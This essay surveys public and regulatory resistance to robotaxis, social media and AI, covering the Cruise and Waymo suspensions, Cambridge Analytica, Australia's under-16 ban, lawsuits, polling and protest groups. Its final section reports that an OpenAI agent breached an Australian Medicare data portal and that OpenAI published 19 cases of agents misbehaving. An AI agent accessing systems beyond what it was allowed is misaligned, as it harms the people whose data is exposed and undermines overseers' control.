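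### Robotaxis need a permit first

A robotaxi is a ride-hailing car that drives itself. Companies that run them in California could not copy Uber's method, because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must issue a permit before the cars can drive on public roads without a person at the wheel. The Public Utilities Commission must separately approve paid rides, and city governments have no veto.

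In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. It approved the expansion even though city officials had objected and the fire department had recorded dozens of cases in which robotaxis got in the way of its crews. Activists had also been disabling the cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods.

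On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide within days. Its parent company, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

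Waymo kept its permits and took over much of the market. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than half a million by November 2026, so the suspension destroyed one company without slowing robotaxis much. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025, but its cars had trouble with construction zones. After incidents in May 2026 led to a first restriction, it paused freeway rides and brought them back gradually from late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on U.S. Route 101, and in a separate incident one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere.

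Waymo's cars have a very good overall crash record. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. An independent study of about 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

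These figures do not cover the DMV's complaint, because a car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anyone does not count as a crash. Waymo's cars also share software, so one flaw could affect all of them, whereas a state can suspend the license of a single human driver who ignores a road closure. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software changes so often that past mileage is an uncertain guide to the current cars' safety, and that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

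The DMV was reacting to the cars' mistakes when it banned them from freeways, so the ban did not depend on a protest movement. The ban is also fairly narrow. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas, and the company continued to carry passengers on city streets. Riders cannot easily get the ban lifted by complaining to a mayor. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can recognize construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond safely.

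## Social media since 2004

Social media services such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok show people posts by other users and make most of their money from advertising. Unlike robotaxi companies, they needed no permit to start. Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook at Harvard in February 2004, and its users organized their first large protest two and a half years later. But the first law in a democracy to bar a large group of people from nearly all the big services took effect in Australia in December 2025, almost 22 years after Facebook began.

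Governments had blocked individual services before then. China blocked Facebook in 2009 to control information during unrest, and India banned TikTok in 2020 after a border clash with China. Those bans had more to do with censorship and foreign policy than with backlash.

### Early goodwill

In September 2006 Facebook introduced the News Feed, which gathered friends' activity into one list. Around 700,000 of Facebook's roughly 10 million users joined a group protesting against it, and word of the group spread partly through the News Feed itself. Zuckerberg apologized and added privacy settings but kept the feature. After a petition and a lawsuit, Facebook did eventually drop Beacon, a 2007 advertising program that showed people what their friends had bought on other websites.

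Politicians mostly admired social media in these years. Barack Obama's 2008 campaign used it to organize volunteers, and in 2011 journalists credited Facebook and Twitter with helping Egyptians overthrow their president. Facebook passed a billion monthly users in 2012, when hardly anyone except privacy groups was campaigning against it.

### The 2016 elections and Cambridge Analytica

That changed in 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump. Critics blamed false stories and targeted advertising on social media. Facebook later said that as many as 126 million Americans might have seen posts from a Russian propaganda company, but that figure does not measure whether the posts changed any votes. Eady and colleagues (2023) found that 1 percent of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 70 percent of exposure to the Russian accounts,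 with no measurable effect on attitudes or voting.

A data leak triggered the backlash. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, offered a personality quiz through a Facebook app, and about 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data on their users' friends too, so Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people, or about 320 per installation. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that later worked for Trump's campaign.

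In December 2015 The Guardian reported the basic facts about Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, to little effect. In March 2018 the Observer and The New York Times reported them again, with testimony from a former employee, and within weeks Zuckerberg was answering questions in Congress. As with Three Mile Island, critics were already organized. When the 2018 reports appeared, legislators, journalists and privacy groups were already investigating Facebook's role in elections.

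Cambridge Analytica's Facebook data probably changed few votes. Britain's data regulator concluded in 2020 that the company had mostly used well-known methods and common technology. The scandal still led the US Federal Trade Commission to fine Facebook $5 billion in July 2019, a record for a privacy case. The fine equaled about 26 days of Facebook's revenue that year, and Facebook's share price rose when the amount leaked.

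### Did criticism slow Facebook's growth?

| Year | Event | Monthly users at year end (billions) | Revenue ($ billions) | Revenue growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | First report on Cambridge Analytica | 1.59 | 17.9 | 44 |
| 2016 | British referendum, Trump's election | 1.86 | 27.6 | 54 |
| 2017 | Hearings on Russian posts | 2.13 | 40.7 | 47 |
| 2018 | Cambridge Analytica scandal, EU data law | 2.32 | 55.8 | 37 |
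| 2019 | $5 billion fine | 2.50 | 70.7 | 27 |
| 2020 | Advertisers' boycott | 2.80 | 86.0 | 22 |
| 2021 | Leak of research on teenagers | 2.91 | 117.9 | 37 |
| 2022 | EU platform law | 2.96 | 116.6 | −1 |
| 2023 | States sue over harm to children | 3.07 | 134.9 | 16 |
| 2024 | Australia passes its ban | not published | 164.5 | 22 |
| 2025 | The ban begins | not published | 201.0 | 22 |

The user numbers cover Facebook alone, while the revenue covers the whole company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. Both come from the company's reports to investors. Percentage growth fell after 2016, as it usually does when a company gets very large. In dollars, revenue grew by $13.0 billion in 2017, $15.2 billion in 2018, $14.9 billion in 2019 and $15.3 billion in 2020, with no obvious effect from the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

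Criticism had a clearer effect on profits. Facebook hired thousands of people to review posts and improve security, and its operating margin, excluding the fine, fell from 50 percent in 2017 to 41 percent in 2019. Some of that decline came from other spending, such as on new data centers.

Meta's annual revenue fell only in 2022, and the biggest identifiable cause was a change Apple had made to the iPhone. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, which made Facebook's advertising less precise, and Meta expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue in 2022 because of the change. A weak advertising market, a strong dollar and competition from TikTok also reduced revenue. Because Apple controlled the iPhone's operating system, it could change the rules without proving harm to a court. Apple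 presented the change as a defense of privacy, so years of criticism of Facebook may have helped it to act, though Apple also had its own advertising business.

The boycotts did much less. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, people urged each other to "delete Facebook", and in a 2018 Pew survey 26 percent of adult American users said they had deleted the app from their phones in the past year. Facebook still gained about 190 million monthly users worldwide that year. Some people who tired of Facebook moved to Instagram, which Facebook had bought in 2012.

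In July 2020 civil rights groups persuaded more than 1,000 companies, including Unilever and Ford, to pause their advertising on Facebook over hate speech on the site. Facebook said its 100 biggest advertisers had supplied only 16 percent of its revenue in the previous quarter. If all of them had stayed away for July, the company would have lost about $1.1 billion, or 1.3 percent of its revenue for the year. The actual loss was smaller because Facebook auctions its advertising space, so when a company like Unilever stops bidding, the next bidder gets the space at a slightly lower price. Facebook's revenue from July to September was 22 percent higher than a year earlier. The campaign against GM food could work through a handful of supermarket chains, but Facebook had millions of advertisers, most of them small.

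### European data and platform law

The EU proposed the General Data Protection Regulation in 2012 and adopted it in 2016, before the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, so the scandal did not cause it. The regulation took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

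Facebook's daily users in Europe fell from 282 million to 278 million between the first and third quarters of 2018, and the company blamed the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect that May. The number was back at 282 million by the end of the year. Meta's largest fine under the law, €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, came to about 1 percent of that year's revenue.

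The law may even have helped the largest companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found in *Privacy and market concentration* that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology vendors just after the law took effect. They also found that the vendor market became 17 percent more concentrated, because websites were more likely to drop small vendors.

The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create and allows fines of up to 6 percent of their revenue. The EU issued the first fine in December 2025, €120 million against X, formerly Twitter. Both laws made companies change how they collect data and handle complaints, but neither kept many people from using social media.

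### Why resistance took so long to bind

Facebook is free, so its users had no price increase to protest, and American antitrust cases usually focus on prices. Users also like the service. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), the median participant wanted about $100 to stay off Facebook for four weeks.

Even people who wish a service did not exist may stay on it because their friends do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok while other students stayed. The average was $59. But the same students would on average have paid $28 to have everyone at their college leave, themselves included. A boycott depends on individuals leaving while others stay, whereas a law can make everyone leave together, which is the outcome these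 students would pay for.

The harm was also spread thinly and hard to trace. People whose data ended up with Cambridge Analytica usually couldn't tell what harm it did them. Opponents of a nuclear plant could go to the people who lived beside it, but opponents of social media had no similar local group to approach.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 has also generally protected the companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Courts threw out many claims before the companies had to hand over internal documents, so the public did not learn what the companies knew. But Section 230 does not explain the whole delay, because European law protected a platform only until it knew about an illegal post, and Europe moved slowly too. Germany did not set deadlines for removing illegal posts until 2017, when it backed them with fines of up to €50 million.

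### The dispute over harm to teenagers

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research on teenagers. In one survey, about a third of the teenage girls who already had body-image problems said that Instagram made those problems worse. The leak shifted the argument from elections and privacy to children, which made it much easier to pass a law. Uber could turn its riders against a mayor, but most of Instagram's teenage users were too young to vote, so politicians had more reason to listen to their parents.

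The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case that social media harms teenagers in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Teenagers' mental health worsened in several countries after about 2012, as smartphones spread. In American government surveys, the share of high school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36 percent in 2011 to 57 percent in 2021. Many other things also changed in those years, including the start of the pandemic, so these figures alone don't show that smartphones or social media caused the rise.

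Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, examined surveys of 355,358 teenagers. Technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in their well-being. In one of the surveys, wearing glasses was more strongly linked to lower well-being than technology use was. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) objected that this analysis combined boys with girls and social media with television. They reanalyzed the same surveys and found correlations of about 0.11 to 0.24 between girls' social media use and poor mental health. Squaring those numbers gives the share of the differences in girls' mental health that social media use could explain, roughly 1 to 6 percent. The correction is fair, but the correlations don't show that social media causes distress, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online.

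Other research comes closer to establishing cause. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. When Facebook arrived, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people differ from the average), about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, adults who left Facebook for four weeks improved by 0.09 standard deviations. Ferguson (2024), a prominent skeptic, found an average effect of 0.088 across 27 experiments, which he could not distinguish statistically from zero.

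The two sides therefore report almost the same number but disagree about what it means. If the measure follows a bell curve, a rise from 36 to 57 percent is a shift of about half a standard deviation, and an effect of 0.085 standard deviations would explain about a sixth of it. But those studies covered mostly adults and college students, and an experiment that takes a few people off Facebook cannot show what happens when a whole school moves its social life online. Social media probably does some harm to the average teenager and more to a minority, but is unlikely to be the only cause of the rise.

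Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, describe the evidence as largely correlational and the reported links as often weak. Australia passed the Act without waiting for stronger evidence.

### Australia's ban for under-16s

Australia's parliament passed a ban on people under 16 holding social media accounts in late November 2024, about a week after the government introduced it. Since December 10, 2025, ten services, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop them from having accounts. According to the Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age*, the law sets no penalties for children or parents. Children may still view anything a service shows to people without accounts.

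Social media companies removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by early March, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report by the Australian regulator eSafety. That is about two accounts for every Australian aged 8 to 15, but eSafety warns that many children had several accounts and that some were inactive. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta had removed 1,536,000 accounts by December 2026, about twice the figure it gave in August.

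The ban reduced children's use of social media much less than it reduced their accounts. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares surveys from just before the ban with others from March and April 2026. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, but the share who used social media at all fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. The share who thought they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent, which would be expected from Bursztyn's results if enough of their friends had left.

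Barnes and colleagues followed 408 teenagers and found that more than 85 percent of those under 16 still used the restricted services after three months. Between 15 and 19 percent used a fake account. The team found no clear difference in use between teenagers just under 16 and those just over it, but it had chosen its sample size to detect a gap of 45 percentage points and could easily have missed a gap of 10. Daily use, however, fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16, so the ban may have had a modest effect on the older children it covers.

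Children mostly did not need workarounds to keep their accounts. In a survey of 898 parents, two-thirds of those whose child still had an account said the service had not yet asked the child to prove their age. Only 7 percent of children reported using software that hides their location, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World’s Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (2026).

The Next Web's *Australia set to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, Bloomberg reports* (2026) says the communications minister announced in October 2026 that the regulator was preparing to sue over five services. The regulator had not yet filed a case. To win, it must show that a company failed to take reasonable steps, and a large number of remaining accounts does not prove that. The government has raised the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$109.2 million, according to InternetUA's *Австралія готує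 судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026). The new maximum is about US$76 million, which Meta took in every three and a half hours in 2025. Reddit is challenging the law in Australia's highest court.

### The countries that followed

| Country | Rule | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Under-16s' accounts linked to a parent's | March 2026 |
| Indonesia | Ban for under-16s | March 2026 |
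| Turkey | Ban for under-15s | Expected in late 2026 |
| Malaysia | Ban for under-16s | Postponed from June 2026 to January 2027 |
| Britain | Ban for under-16s | Planned for early 2027 |
| United Arab Emirates | Ban for under-15s | Expected in mid-2027 |

These dates come mostly from Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*, published in July 2026. Britain announced its plan in June, according to ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026). By October, more than 60 countries were considering limits, but only seven had a ban in effect, according to Tech Policy Press. Not all of them copied Australia. China has restricted children's time online since 2019, and Brazil passed its law before Australia's ban began.

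Malaysia postponed its ban after companies declined to check users' government identity documents as required, saying the checks would put users' data at risk. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or opposed full bans. The European Commission has proposed a ban for under-13s and restrictions for under-15s, while Canada's bill focuses on making the services safer.

Even a strictly enforced ban would cost the companies little at first, because children under 16 bring in a small share of their advertising revenue. It could cost them more later if people who start at 16 use social media less as adults, but nobody will know for years whether they do.

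### The American trials

American lawyers found a way around Section 230 by suing over how companies design their services. Their lawsuits focus on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, more than on what the videos show. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2021, when it let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's driving speed. Lawyers have since used the same approach in lawsuits against AI companion apps.

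On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to Huamani (2026), in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (Common Dreams, 2026) notes that a New Mexico case had produced a verdict the day before. The Los Angeles judge refused a new trial, and Meta and YouTube appealed in July.

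The largest case ended in August, when Meta agreed, during a federal trial of claims by 29 states, to pay $16.68 billion (Novak Jones, *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children*, 2026). The agreement settled claims by 47 states and requires stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The payment is more than three times the 2019 privacy fine, but Meta had grown since then, and the sum equals about 30 days of its 2025 revenue.

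The settlement also spared Meta a verdict in that trial. Private lawsuits continue (ABC News, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026), and the appeals from Los Angeles may matter more than the settlement. Thousands of people have filed similar claims. If 3,000 of them each won $6 million, the total would be $18 billion, and more could follow. If the appeals court decides that Section 230 covers design after all, most of those claims could fail.

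### Libra, the currency that never launched

Facebook met much faster resistance when it tried to enter finance. In June 2019 it announced Libra, a digital currency backed by a reserve of ordinary currencies, and planned to launch it with 27 partners in 2020. Within hours France's finance minister said that Libra must not become a sovereign currency, and the chair of the US House committee on financial services asked Facebook to stop work on it.

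Banks and payment companies need regulators' approval to operate. In October 2019, two US senators warned Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that regulators would examine all of their payment business more closely if they joined Libra, Facebook's planned digital currency. All three left the project within days. Facebook and its remaining partners dropped the plan to back Libra with a basket of currencies and renamed it Diem, but American regulators never let it launch. The partners sold its technology in January 2022 for a little under $200 million.

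Libra had no users who would miss it, and its opponents did not need to prove that it had hurt anyone. Governments also had a direct interest in stopping it, because a private currency available to more than two billion people could have weakened their control over money. Their opposition fits Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that rulers block technologies that threaten their power. Facebook's reputation after Cambridge Analytica made Libra easier to refuse, but regulators had the authority to refuse it regardless.

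Political opposition stopped Facebook's digital currency, Libra, but similar currencies kept growing. Tether, a dollar-backed digital currency, had started small in 2014 and attracted far less political attention than Libra. Digital currencies of this kind were worth less than $10 billion in total when Facebook announced Libra and about $300 billion by late 2025. In July 2025, the United States passed a law to license them.

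## Public opposition to AI since 2022

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Opponents of AI organized within months, whereas Facebook had enjoyed about a decade of goodwill. Artists sued the makers of image generators in January 2023, Hollywood's writers went on strike in May, and the protest group PauseAI formed that spring.

Even before the strike, on March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks while it made privacy changes. But the authority was applying existing European data law, and the order did little to slow ChatGPT elsewhere.

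### Concern rose early, then leveled off

The longest American survey series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results so far.

| Survey | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) |
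|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

The 2021 survey used slightly different wording. The December 2022 survey ended less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release, so nearly all the rise came in the next eight months. Concern then stayed level for three years while AI systems became far more capable.

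On other questions, opinion is still becoming more negative. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a March poll by Quinnipiac University in which 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. The difference from Pew's results may be partly because Pew offers a middle answer, which people can keep choosing even as they grow more worried. In Pew's own polling, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly slipped from 31 to 27 percent after two years of improvement.

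Americans are unusually worried about AI. Pew surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, and in the median country, 34 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI. The share ranged from 16 percent in South Korea to about 50 percent in the United States and Italy.

### Are the opponents a vocal minority?

More Americans are negative about AI than positive, so supporters of AI are wrong when they sometimes dismiss its opponents as a vocal minority. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys from 2026 that chose their respondents at random, leaving out polls that anyone can join. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In October, for example, 57 percent said AI was bad for society and 42 percent said it was good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*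 (2026). Seventeen percent chose "extremely bad" and 2 percent chose "extremely good".

Polls suggest that more Americans want AI slowed than stopped. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, offered four options for the pace of development. Forty-seven percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. A 2025 poll by a campaign group, Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, reported 64 percent support for an "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe. Many of those people would probably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered it as an option, as Quinnipiac's did.

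Milder restrictions have broad support. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to a race with countries like China. But neither question involved giving up anything respondents use. A voter who backs safety standards might feel differently about a rule that made a chatbot slower or doubled its price.

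Voters also care more about other issues than about AI. In a May 2026 poll that asked about AI by itself, 77 percent of voters called federal action on AI rules extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). When an October poll asked what the next Congress should put first, about 8 in 10 voters named the cost of living and 7 in 10 the war in Iran (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that AI ranked well behind the economy. Neither party has much credibility on AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on it, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither.

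Meanwhile, AI use keeps growing. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of adults have tried a major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024. In the ABC News poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, more than said it was good for society. This resembles the case of the students who used TikTok but would have paid for everyone to leave it. Young adults are especially negative. Among those under 30, 65 percent called AI bad for society, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports that their concern is still rising. AI companies therefore cannot count on their users to defend them in politics, as Uber's riders defended Uber, but they have little reason to fear a boycott.

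### Writers and artists

Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days from May 2, 2023, and its actors for 118 days from July 14. Both strikes were partly about AI and partly about pay from streaming. Under the writers' contract, a studio cannot use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and cannot force a writer to use AI. The actors won a requirement that studios get their consent and pay them when making digital copies of them.

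In 2023, Hollywood writers and actors won contracts with what were probably the first lasting restrictions that organized opponents secured against the new generation of AI. The writers got theirs ten months after ChatGPT's release. The unions had leverage because the studios could not make most films and shows without their members. The contracts changed how studios use AI more than they slowed its adoption, since studios may still use it.

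A contract also binds only the companies that sign it. In September 2025 the AI company Particle6 presented a synthetic actress, Tilly Norwood, at a Zurich film festival event and said talent agencies were interested. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) recounts that American and British actors' unions condemned the synthetic actress within days. The unions could do little beyond pressing studios not to use it.

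Copyright law looked more threatening, because developers train their models on huge collections of books, articles and pictures. Authors, artists and The New York Times sued. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, could legally train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. It had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. The same month it announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors, more than eight times the settlement.

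Britain's government asked the public in 2025 how copyright should apply to AI. Of the 10,112 people and groups who responded through its website, 88 percent wanted AI companies to obtain a license in every case, and 3 percent backed the government's preferred plan, under which copyright owners would have had to opt out of AI training. Respondents chose to take part, so the results reflect how strongly creators organized, not what Britons in general think. Woodbridge and O'Hare compare them with a survey of 16,000 creators by Adobe, which sells AI tools, in which 86 percent already used generative AI. The two results are compatible, since an illustrator can use AI to clean up a sketch and still want to be paid when a company trains AI on her work.

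Some shops have also refused to sell AI-generated work. The music site Bandcamp banned AI music in January 2026. But a musician can upload the same song elsewhere, and no small group of sites controls access to listeners the way British supermarkets controlled access to shoppers.

### Workers facing automation

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of American workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up 7 points in a year. Most of them have no union that can shut down an industry, so they depend on politicians for protection. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people.

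For *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), Chueri and Törnberg searched in many languages for passages about AI and work in 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They used a language model to record whether each passage presented AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response it proposed, and they validated its coding.

| Proposed response | Share of mentions (%) |
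|---|---|
| Encourage adoption and investment | 55.2 |
| Regulate or restrict | 21.8 |
| Train workers | 20.6 |
| Compensate people who lose | 2.3 |

Even in 2026, the subject came up in less than 1 percent of speeches. Conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties mostly wanted faster adoption. Social democrats saw threat and opportunity about equally but still leaned toward adoption, and greens split evenly between regulation and investment. Only the radical left mainly wanted restrictions. The radical right sided with the mainstream right, although earlier research finds that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. Many workers who are likely to lose from the technology therefore support parties that promote it.

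The 21.8 percent figure overstates support for slowing AI, because the category includes modest safeguards, such as giving workers a say in how employers use AI, as well as moratoria. Parties in government were also more favorable to AI than parties in opposition, after accounting for party family, country and year, so some parties may criticize AI less once they win office. The study covers discussion of work and does not examine legislation, child safety or copyright.

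Compensation might not end these workers' opposition even if parliaments offered it. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a third of workers mainly valued the work itself, 26 percent the pay, 23 percent the company of others, and 17 percent the status. These groups were spread evenly across income levels. Most workers said they would quit for a guaranteed income equal to their current salary or less, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 percent of it.

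In general, workers who mainly valued pay were the most pessimistic about AI's political effects and the keenest to dismantle existing institutions. Among people who expected AI to damage jobs in their own industry, however, pessimism and the belief that politics is "rigged" rose most steeply in the other three groups. Mokyr doubted that winners could organize payments to losers, and the survey results suggest that even a generous payment would not make up for what some losers mind losing. The evidence is only suggestive, because the questions were hypothetical and gloomy people may expect the worst of both AI and politics. Jacobs also works at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

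### Parents and Character.AI

Parents got a law on AI passed faster than workers did. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters or companions. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In May 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the case, and other families sued too. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death.

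Garcia testified for a California bill on companion chatbots, which became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. A similar New York law took effect in November 2025. Both laws are binding, but neither bans companion chatbots. Character.AI went further in November 2025 and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with several of the families.

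The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, but in early December a buyer won its platform for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. The lawsuits and the loss of its youngest users surely hurt the company, but Google had also hired away its founders in 2024, and people could get companionship from general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The company says the service will keep running under the buyer, without the accounts or data of under-18s. A scandal similarly helped ruin the robotaxi company Cruise while its rivals kept growing.

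*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why the parents got further than most. It examines 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of whoever built or used an AI system. Success depended on several conditions at once, including a harm that people could see and trace to someone, a broad coalition, and an authority able to enforce a decision. Garcia could name the product and the company, and a state legislature was willing to act. By contrast, workers who lose a job usually cannot show that AI was the reason. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented cases, so their sample cannot show how often opponents win, but the victories it includes were often partial or reversible.

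### PauseAI and Stop AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands soon afterward, wants an international treaty to impose a longer pause. It holds legal protests and lobbies politicians. In June 2025 about 60 people demonstrated at Google DeepMind's London office over a late safety report, and 60 British members of parliament later signed an open letter making the same complaint, but no law resulted.

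Stop AI, formed in 2024 in Oakland, California, wants a permanent ban on AI that matches all human abilities. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them. In late 2025 the group expelled a co-founder who, according to one of its leaders, had punched him in an argument about the organization. When the co-founder disappeared days later, Stop AI warned OpenAI and the police that he might be violent, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed. The blockades have had no apparent effect on OpenAI beyond changes to its security.

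Protest has spread well beyond these groups. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, list demonstrations in India, Britain and France, American students booing graduation speakers who mention AI, and vandalism at a research institute in Montréal. They argue that such protest backfires because "AI" covers many different systems, and attacking them as a single thing makes AI sound like one unstoppable force, which is how its makers like to promote it.

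The complaint about vagueness is fair, and opponents with precise targets, such as the screenwriters and Garcia, achieved more. But the public shows little sign of having accepted the companies' story. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting alone.

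### The incidents and warnings of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes tougher rules under discussion in November, which were planned but not yet in force five months after the breach.

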